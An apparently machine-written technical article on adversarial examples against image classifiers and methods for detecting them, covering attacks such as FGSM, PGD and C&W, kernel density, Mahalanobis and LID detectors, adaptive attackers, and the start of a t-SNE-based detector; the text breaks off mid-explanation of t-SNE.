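# Detecting adversarial examples with non-linear dimensionality reduction and density estimation, and the problem of adaptive attackers

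## Adversarial examples, detectors and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person still sees the original class. In the standard example, a neural network classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a faint pattern is added to its pixels, though the photograph still looks like a panda. Researchers have tried to defend against such inputs either by training the network so that small changes no longer alter its output, or by leaving the network alone and adding a detector that accepts inputs or rejects them as adversarial.

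One family of detectors compresses a network's internal activity to a few dimensions, estimates how densely normal data fill the compressed space, and rejects inputs that land where normal data are rare. *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio, 2019) describes such a detector, built with t-SNE, a non-linear method that maps points to two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The detector did well against attackers who took no account of it. The paper left attackers who do take account of it to future work, and they pose most of the difficulty for this kind of detector.

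Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the label a deep network gave it. They found a change that is hard to see for every network and every sample they studied. Random noise causes far fewer errors. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while much smaller adversarial changes left none.

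### The definition and the two norms

Write $x$ for a natural input, $y$ for its true class and $f$ for the classifier. Under the usual definition, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, $x'$ is an adversarial example when

$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Most authors also require $f(x) = y$, so that the perturbation changes the prediction. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong class.

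This formula leaves out the person. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes the person as a second classifier whose label must stay the same. The shorter definition assumes that the budget $\epsilon$ is small enough that the true class cannot have changed. With a large budget that assumption fails, and an "adversarial example" may just be a ruined picture.

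Two distances matter for what follows, both on the vector of pixel changes:

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| .$$

L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than $\epsilon$. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1.0 under both. A paper therefore needs to state the norm along with the budget. It also needs to state the pixel scale, since some papers use 0 to 1 and others 0 to 255.

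### Layers and feature vectors

A feed-forward network computes its answer in stages. Layer $i$ multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$F^i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^i F^{i-1}(x) + b^i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, the logits $Z(x)$. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, and the prediction is the class with the highest one.

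The feature vector of an input at layer $i$ is the list of activations $F^i(x)$. In the MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner used in their attack work, the last hidden layer has 200 units, so each digit becomes a point in a 200-dimensional space just before the network reduces it to ten logits. Images of the same class tend to lie near one another in this space, which is why detectors use features instead of pixels. There is also some support for treating the vector as a whole. Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions in a layer's activation space were as interpretable as individual units, and concluded that most of the meaning is in the space, not in single units.

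### Four attacks

Tests of detectors often use the same four attacks. All of them use the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction to push each pixel.

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step of full size, up or down in every pixel, in whichever direction raises the training loss $J$:

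$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

The panda is an FGSM example with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the effect to the near-linear behaviour of networks. For a linear unit with $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, an FGSM step moves the activation by $\epsilon m n$, so invisible changes to the individual inputs add up when $n$ is large.

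**BIM**, the basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats that step at a small size $\alpha$. After each step it clips the result back into the L∞ budget around the original:

$$x'_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_N, y))\}, \qquad x'_0 = x .$$

They moved each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale per step, which for a budget of 16 meant 20 steps.

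**PGD**, projected gradient descent, has the same update, with $\Pi$ for the projection back onto the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started BIM from random points inside the budget. With 100,000 restarts on a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as a sign that PGD is close to the best attack that uses only gradients. For an L2 budget, the usual variant steps along the gradient scaled to unit length instead of along its sign. Carlini and colleagues regard BIM and PGD as nearly identical apart from the random start, so testing a defence on both does not test it against two substantially different attacks.

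**C&W** is the work of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the budget and raise the loss; C&W looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class $t$. The L2 version solves

$$\min_{x'} \ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right).$$

The term $\ell$ falls as the logit of class $t$ rises relative to the largest of the others, and it stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$ the result only just crosses into the wrong class, while a larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident misclassification. A binary search sets $c$, the weight between closeness and misclassification. The attack takes far more computation than FGSM, which needs one gradient step. In their comparison of variants, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of the search with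 10,000 gradient steps in each. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, had cut the success rate of older attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but C&W succeeded against it every time. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses C&W alongside FGSM, as the stronger and more computationally demanding benchmark.

Biggio and Roli point out that minimal perturbations suit the study of a network's sensitivity, whereas someone trying to get past a system would use the largest perturbation allowed to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. This matters for a detector because an input on the border between two classes may be easier to spot than one deep inside the wrong class.

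### Robust classifiers and detectors

To make a classifier robust is to make it give the right answer on $x'$. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a game between training and attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD searches for the inner maximum, and the outer minimization trains the parameters $\theta$ on whatever the attack finds. Their 2017 models kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against the strongest attacks they ran. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it has to keep generating new attacks.

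A detector leaves the classifier unchanged, computes a suspicion score $s(x)$, and rejects the input when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Crecchi and colleagues treat the combined system as a classifier with $N+1$ classes, in which the extra class means "adversarial". The attacker must now find an $x'$ within the budget that the classifier gets wrong and the detector also accepts. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, observe that researchers turned to detection because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved so hard. Detection seems easier because the detector only has to flag the input as abnormal, not identify its correct class.

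The manifold hypothesis suggests what a detector might notice. A 28 × 28 image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space looks like static. The hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions, and that their feature vectors inside the network do the same. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input would rarely hit. Crecchi and colleagues take the pockets to lie off the manifold, though close to nearly every test image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) likewise lists a push off the manifold as one explanation of why attacks work. If that is right, which experiments have to test, an adversarial example lands where normal data are sparse, and a density estimate will expose it.

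### What the attacker knows

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker, who differ only in what they know about the detector. One of the ten, by Grosse and colleagues, retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. How well it works on MNIST depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Adaptive? | Result against the detector of Grosse and colleagues |
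|---|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | The classifier, but not that a detector exists | No | Detector catches 98.5% of C&W examples |
| Limited knowledge | The type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data | Yes | 98% of attacks succeed; mean L2 change 5.3, against 5.1 with no defence |
| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the detector's parameters | Yes | 100% of attacks succeed; mean L2 change 2.26, against 2.05 with no defence |

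The zero-knowledge attacker runs C&W on the undefended classifier. The attacker with perfect knowledge minimises a loss that covers both the classifier and the detector. The attacker with limited knowledge trains a substitute on other data, attacks the substitute, and relies on transfer, the tendency of examples made for one model to fool another. Transfer needs larger changes, so the distances in the middle row are higher.

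The 2017 paper applies the label "adaptive, white-box" only to the perfect-knowledge attack. Carlini and colleagues later used "adaptive" in its general security sense, for any attacker who adapts to what the defender has done, which makes the limited-knowledge attack adaptive as well. This broader sense is more useful. Under it, an attack is adaptive if its designer knew about the detector and set out to fool it along with the classifier, and it is also white-box if the attacker has all the parameters. Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" differently from the 2017 paper, for an attacker who can query a system but knows almost nothing about its insides.

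Carlini and colleagues hold that tests against non-adaptive attacks have very little value, because failing one is enough to reject a detector but passing is only a minimum requirement. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as fresh random numbers for each input. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and the training algorithm and send queries. Carlini and Wagner, whose 2017 paper included the zero-knowledge case, have since said that they regret not making clear why they included it, and they ask others not to cite the paper to justify zero-knowledge evaluations.

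### Scoring a detector

At each threshold $\tau$, a detector has a true-positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of normal inputs it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting one against the other for all thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

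AUC needs no threshold, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their tests of a detector by Metzen and colleagues, which takes the classifier's inner layers as input, show why a detection rate alone is not enough. The detector caught 99% of examples from FGSM and 99% from another simple attack. Against the C&W attack, still in a zero-knowledge test, the best version they could train caught 81% but rejected 28% of normal images.

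None of these figures shows what happens as the attacker's budget grows. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring this with a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy under attack against increasing $\epsilon$. A classifier that is more accurate than another at $\epsilon = 0$ may lose its accuracy at a smaller $\epsilon$. Their example is a robot's vision system for 28 household objects, to which they and their colleagues had added a rule rejecting images whose features lay far from the training data. The rule helped only against small L2 changes. At larger budgets, the features of the altered images became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the images still looked nothing like it.

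Plotting the curve for a detector requires a convention for how rejected inputs count towards accuracy. Crecchi and colleagues count a rejected adversarial input as a correct answer. The curve is also a check on the attack. An attacker with a large enough budget can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should eventually fall to chance. If it stays high across a very wide range of budgets, that suggests the attack is not working properly.

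A detector with a high detection rate and a fairly low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms if adversarial inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and rejects 9,990 of the 99,900 normal ones, so under 1% of its alarms are correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% raises that share to about 9%, and raising it to half would take a false-positive rate just under 0.1%. On a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and normal inputs, the original detector would look much better, with about 90% of its alarms correct. The rate of attack is seldom known in advance, and the attacker can change it.

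## Detecting adversarial examples by the density of a network's internal features

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector that estimates density in the network's feature space without compressing it first. The detector's weaknesses are a large part of the argument for compression.

### The kernel density detector

For an input $x$, the detector works in four steps:

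1. Run $x$ through the network, and record the predicted class $t$ and the feature vector $\phi(x)$, which holds the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Take the set $X_t$ of training points of class $t$, with their feature vectors.
3. Compute a kernel density estimate (KDE) at $\phi(x)$ from those vectors.
4. Reject $x$ if the estimate falls below a threshold.

With a Gaussian kernel, the estimate is

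$$\hat K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The estimate centres a smooth bump on each training point and averages the heights of all the bumps at $\phi(x)$. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width of the bumps. The formula omits the constant that would make the density integrate to one, which does not matter because the detector only compares scores with a threshold.

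The detector uses the predicted class because the attack has changed the prediction. If the network labels an altered image of a panda "gibbon", the density estimate shows whether the image's features lie among those of real gibbon images. Feinman and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because they thought deeper layers straighten out the surfaces on which the classes lie, making distances between feature vectors more meaningful than distances between images.

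Suppose the feature space had only one dimension, and the training points of class $t$ lay at 0, 0.5 and 1. With $\sigma = 1$, an input at 0.5 scores $(e^{-0.25} + 1 + e^{-0.25})/3 \approx 0.85$. An input at 3 scores $(e^{-9} + e^{-6.25} + e^{-4})/3 \approx 0.007$. Any threshold between the two accepts the input at 0.5 and rejects the one at 3. Changing the bandwidth changes the scores a lot:

| Input | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
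|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, between two training points | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| 0.5, on a training point | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.998 |
| 3, far from all of them | practically 0 | 0.007 | 0.94 |

At $\sigma = 0.1$ the bumps are so narrow that they leave gaps in the estimate, and an ordinary input at 0.25 scores about 260 times lower than one at 0.5. At $\sigma = 10$ the bumps are so wide that the outlier at 3 looks almost as normal as the rest. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most likely under the estimate. They also note that more training data allow a smaller bandwidth, since the gaps between points shrink.

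The defender often learns the threshold from data. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that fits a logistic regression to the density scores of normal and adversarial examples. This avoids setting the threshold by hand, but the defender has to guess which attacks to use to generate the adversarial examples.

### Adversarial examples close to the wrong class

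Feinman and colleagues assume that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and they distinguish three places where one can end up:

- **Far from the wrong class.** The attack has crossed the decision boundary, but the input is nowhere near the training points of the class it now belongs to.
- **Close to the wrong class, far from the boundary.** The surface of the wrong class may have a "pocket" in it, for instance, and the input sits inside.
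- **Close to the wrong class and close to the boundary.** The two classes nearly touch, and the input lies between them.

Density detects adversarial inputs well only when they are far from the wrong class. When they are close, the bumps around that class's training points still cover them. In the one-dimensional example with $\sigma = 1$, an adversarial input at 1.2 scores 0.60 and the training point at 1 scores 0.72, and a threshold between them would also reject many normal inputs. Attacks also tend to move inputs toward the wrong class. When Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of a BIM attack, the density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the prediction changed.

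For inputs near the boundary they added a second score based on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network. Normally the whole network is active once training is over. They left dropout on, ran each input through the network $T = 50$ times, and measured how much the outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$ varied:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \hat y_j^{\top}\hat y_j \;-\; \left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\hat y_j\right\|^2 .$$

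If every run gives the same output, $U$ is 0. If half the runs put all the probability on one class and half on another, $U$ is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. An input near a decision boundary should have a high $U$, because dropping a few units can change the predicted class. The theoretical support for $U$ is Gal and Ghahramani's result that a network trained with dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Neither score is well suited to detecting adversarial examples in a pocket far from any boundary, where the density is fairly high and $U$ is low.

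### What Feinman and colleagues measured

They tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and attacked only images that the networks had classified correctly. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, the variant of C&W that changes as few pixels as possible, and JSMA, which alters a few pixels at a time according to their influence on the chosen wrong class. They ran two versions of BIM, one that stopped as soon as the prediction changed and one that continued well past the decision boundary.

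For each adversarial image they also made a noisy one with a random change of matching size, and they counted noisy images as normal. This makes the test harder and more realistic, since a classifier usually copes with noise (the MNIST network got 97.2% of noisy digits right) and a detector that rejects every slightly unusual image would be a nuisance. A logistic regression combined the density and dropout scores. Its AUCs were:

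| Dataset | FGSM | BIM, stopped at the boundary | BIM, past the boundary | JSMA | C&W | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.926 |
| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.954 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.855 |

An overall AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 is good but leaves many errors. On CIFAR-10, a random adversarial image looks less suspicious than a random normal or noisy one about one time in seven. Combining the density and dropout scores worked better than using either alone, and the two seem to detect different things. On CIFAR-10, running BIM past the decision boundary lowered the density of 98.8% of images but raised the dropout score of only 4%, presumably because the network had become very confident in the wrong answer. When BIM stopped at the boundary, the dropout score was the better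 signal, rising for 83.4% of images while density fell for 76.4%.

Feinman and colleagues describe the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm", which is only partly right. Neither score requires adversarial examples, but the logistic regression that weights the two scores was trained on examples from the same four attacks used in the test. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the weighting works against an unfamiliar attack.

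### A stronger attack, still unaware of the detector

Carlini and Wagner re-tested the density score and the dropout score separately, using the L2 version of the C&W attack on the undefended classifier. The density score detected the adversarial examples on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial example had a higher density than its original 80% of the time.

That is nearly the reverse of the earlier finding, in which C&W lowered the density of 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images. The most likely reason is the size of the changes. The C&W images in the 2017 detector paper differed from their originals by a mean L2 distance of 2.70, because an attack that changes few pixels has to change each one a lot. Carlini and Wagner needed a mean of only 0.169, about a sixteenth as much, to fool their own undefended CIFAR-10 network. Perturbation size may not explain all of the difference, because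 they also used a different network, a ResNet with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the earlier one.

The 80% figure compares images pairwise, so it isn't a detection rate. Still, a rule that rejects low densities is unlikely to work if the attack usually raises the density. Rejecting high densities instead would not help much either, because it would reject the most typical normal images.

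The dropout score did better, catching 75% of the C&W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Both scores fail against an attacker who tries to evade them, though on MNIST the attacker must make considerably larger changes to the image. Carlini and Wagner suggest that density worked on MNIST because the detector is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier running on the network's features, and similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

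### Why density estimation degrades in high dimension

Kernel density estimation averages over nearby training points, but in a space of many dimensions hardly any points are nearby, which is one form of the curse of dimensionality. Suppose data are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, and we want a smaller cube that contains a tenth of them. In one dimension it needs a side of 0.1, and in ten dimensions 0.79. In 200 dimensions, the size of the last hidden layer in Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, it needs a side of 0.99, so it covers 99% of the range of every feature and is hardly local.

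Distances also become more alike as the dimension grows. For two random points from a standard Gaussian distribution in $n$ dimensions, the squared distance has mean $2n$ and standard deviation $2\sqrt{2n}$. In two dimensions both are 4, so some pairs are very close and others far apart. In 200 dimensions the mean is 400 and the standard deviation is only 40.

No bandwidth $\sigma$ works well for the density estimate. With $\sigma = 1$, a training point whose squared distance is one standard deviation below the mean contributes $e^{40}$ times as much as an average one, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the nearest point. With $\sigma = 20$, that point contributes only about 10% more than an average one, and nearly every input gets the same score.

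More data would improve the estimate very slowly. For a smooth density and the best possible bandwidth, the mean squared error of a kernel density estimate from $N$ points in $n$ dimensions shrinks in proportion to $N^{-4/(4+n)}$. Halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions, 11 times as much in ten, and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times as much in 200. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

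Estimating density is less hopeless for real features, because they don't fill all 200 dimensions. If they lie near a surface of, say, five dimensions, the distances between neighbours behave more as they would in five dimensions. Compressing the features first can therefore help. If a map reduces them to two or three dimensions while keeping neighbours together, a few thousand points are enough to estimate the density. But compression also discards information, some of which may be what distinguishes an adversarial example.

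### Gaussian classes and the Mahalanobis distance

Another way round the shortage of data is to assume a shape for each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the feature vectors $f(x)$ of each class $c$ as a Gaussian cloud. Every class has its own mean, and all of them share one covariance matrix, which describes how far the cloud extends in each direction:

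$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}.$$

The confidence score of an input is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the centre of the normal data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. If a two-dimensional cloud has a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along the other, a point 2 units from the centre along the wide axis has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, while a point 2 units away along the narrow axis has 16. The kernel density detector uses Euclidean distance, which treats both points as equally far from the centre.

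Lee and colleagues chose Gaussians because Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. If the features of each class are Gaussian with a shared $\Sigma$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ as proportional to $\exp(\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c)$, where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the data. The quadratic term $f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f$ is the same for every class and cancels, leaving a softmax classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. However, a network can have a softmax layer without its features being Gaussian. As a check, they assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as the network's own softmax.

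Sharing the covariance matrix across classes matters in practice. For a layer with 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can help to estimate. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images for each of its 100 classes. A separate 512 × 512 matrix estimated from 500 images has no inverse, so the distance would be undefined without some further correction.

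The full detector adds two steps. Before scoring, it moves the input slightly in the direction that raises $M$, which tends to widen the gap between the scores of normal and abnormal inputs. It also computes the score at several layers and combines the scores with a logistic regression. In a related task, distinguishing SVHN images from the CIFAR-10 images the network was trained on, these steps raised the detection rate from 54.5% to 96.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%. When C&W was used to attack a CIFAR-10 ResNet without taking the detector into account, the full detector caught 95.8% of the adversarial examples at the same false-positive rate, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method.

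### Local intrinsic dimensionality

That earlier method, from *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma et al., 2018), measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid. In general, the count grows as the radius to the power $m$, where $m$ is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

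To estimate $m$, take the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from the input to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and let $r_{\max}$ be the largest of them. If the count grows as the $m$-th power, then $\log(r_{\max}/r_j)$ has an average of about $1/m$, which gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log(r_{\max}/r_j)}.$$

The estimate is 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. An input on the data manifold has neighbours at a wide range of distances, some of them very close. The neighbours of an input pushed off the manifold are all about equally far away, so its LID should be higher. The detector computes LID at many layers, using neighbours from a small random batch of normal data, and again passes the results to a logistic regression.

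Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, soon found in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that LID was ineffective against adversarial examples made on a different network and transferred to the classifier. One might expect these examples to be easier to detect, because the attacker knows less about the classifier.

### How the scores compare

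Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, compared the Mahalanobis and LID detectors with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data without estimating a density. They used two network architectures, three datasets and four attacks, for a total of 24 settings. The support vector machine had the best AUC among the single detectors in 12 settings. Each detector caught some adversarial examples that the others missed, and a combination of all three had the best AUC in 22 settings, counting one tie.

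They also found that the most informative layer depends on the attack. On DenseNet, it was a middle layer for FGSM and the last layer for BIM, while for C&W it varied with the dataset. A detector that uses only the last hidden layer, like the 2017 one, will therefore miss some useful information. As they expected, the detectors performed worse when tuned on FGSM alone and tested on other attacks.

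The Mahalanobis detector is still a standard baseline, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), and newer methods do not always beat it. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced its covariance matrix with estimates that resist outliers and allow for differences between classes. This version matched or beat the 2018 detector on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and BIM, but lost to it on CIFAR-100 under C&W and DeepFool, an attack that searches for a very small L2 change. The paper attributes the loss to unstable covariance estimates in a high-dimensional space with many classes, even though it had already reduced the dimension with a random projection. *AEGIS* (2026) also says that Mahalanobis and LID scores often deteriorate on deeper networks and complex high-dimensional data, though only in a review of earlier work.

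The broadest recent comparison of these scores is by Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*. They tested models that connect images with text. One was CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space. Another was ALBEF, which also has an encoder that merges the two. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. As a baseline they used MCM, an existing score that relies on how closely an image matches the names of the possible classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all four geometric scores reached an AUC above 0.99 on these two models. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the results were more mixed:

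| Score | CLIP, attack on the image embedding | ALBEF, attack on the image embedding | ALBEF, attack on the merged embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (baseline) | 0.861 | 0.922 | 0.630 |
| Kernel density | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.668 |
| Mean distance to the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.519 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.814 |
| LID | 0.993 | 0.919 | 0.788 |

No score was best in every case. Plain nearest-neighbour distance beat kernel density when the attack targeted the image embedding (the image encoder's output vector), but it did little better than chance, and worse than the baseline, when the attack targeted ALBEF's merged embedding. LID scored slightly below the baseline in one column. The kernel density score of 0.668 is worse than it may look, because catching 95% of those adversarial images would have meant rejecting 82% of the normal ones.

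The very high values in the CLIP column are probably due in part to the set-up, because the attacks displaced the image embedding and the detectors measured how far that same embedding had moved from normal data. For the attack on the merged embedding, which comes later in the network, three of the four detection scores still used only the image encoder's output, and they did much worse.

*GradID* (2025) reports strong but narrower results. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of the network's gradients instead of its activations. On CIFAR-10, it detected every adversarial example from three of five attacks and at least 92.7% from the other two. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, it detected at least 85.4% per attack. Its thresholds are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the score. If those percentiles come from normal images, the detector rejects about a fifth of normal inputs.

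*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) covers inputs with much larger changes, around 12 in L2 distance on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis score detected all of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, while two scores based on the network's outputs detected none. This result also holds only for an attacker who ignores the detector.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also found that, in CLIP, adversarial embeddings had unusually large components in the directions along which normal embeddings vary least. A detector that used linear compression to keep only the directions of greatest variance would lose this evidence. It could still use some differences between the normal and adversarial distributions, because they also differed along the leading directions, most of all in the first 20.

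## The t-SNE detector of Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio

Estimating a density in two or three dimensions takes only a few thousand points, but the quality of the estimate is limited by the map that produced those dimensions. Crecchi and colleagues' 2019 detector uses t-SNE, which is mostly used to visualize high-dimensional data. Some of the properties that make its pictures easy to read cause problems for density estimation.

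### How t-SNE makes a map

t-SNE takes $n$ points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in a high-dimensional space and looks for $n$ points $y_1,\dots,y_n$, usually in the plane, that have the same neighbours. The method comes from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It turns distances into probabilities in both spaces, then moves the map points until the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible.

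In the original space, the similarity of $x_j$ to $x_i$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{i|i}=0 .$$

This puts a Gaussian bump on $x_i$ and gives every other point a share of probability according to the height of the bump there. The shares add up to 1. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point, and the user controls it indirectly by choosing the perplexity:

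$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i} .$$

Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours a point has, and typical values lie between 5 and 50. Suppose a point has only three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 4. With $\sigma_i = 1$, their shares are 0.82, 0.18 and 0.0005, which gives a perplexity of 1.6. With $\sigma_i = 2$, the shares are 0.54, 0.37 and 0.08, and the perplexity rises to 2.5. If the user sets the perplexity to 2.5, a binary search therefore finds $\sigma_i \approx 2$.

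t-SNE then combines the two directions into one number per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$. This guarantees that the similarities of any one point to all the others add up to at least $1/2n$. Without that guarantee, a distant outlier would have similarities close to zero, and it could sit anywhere in the map at almost no cost.

In the map, the similarities follow a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}} .$$

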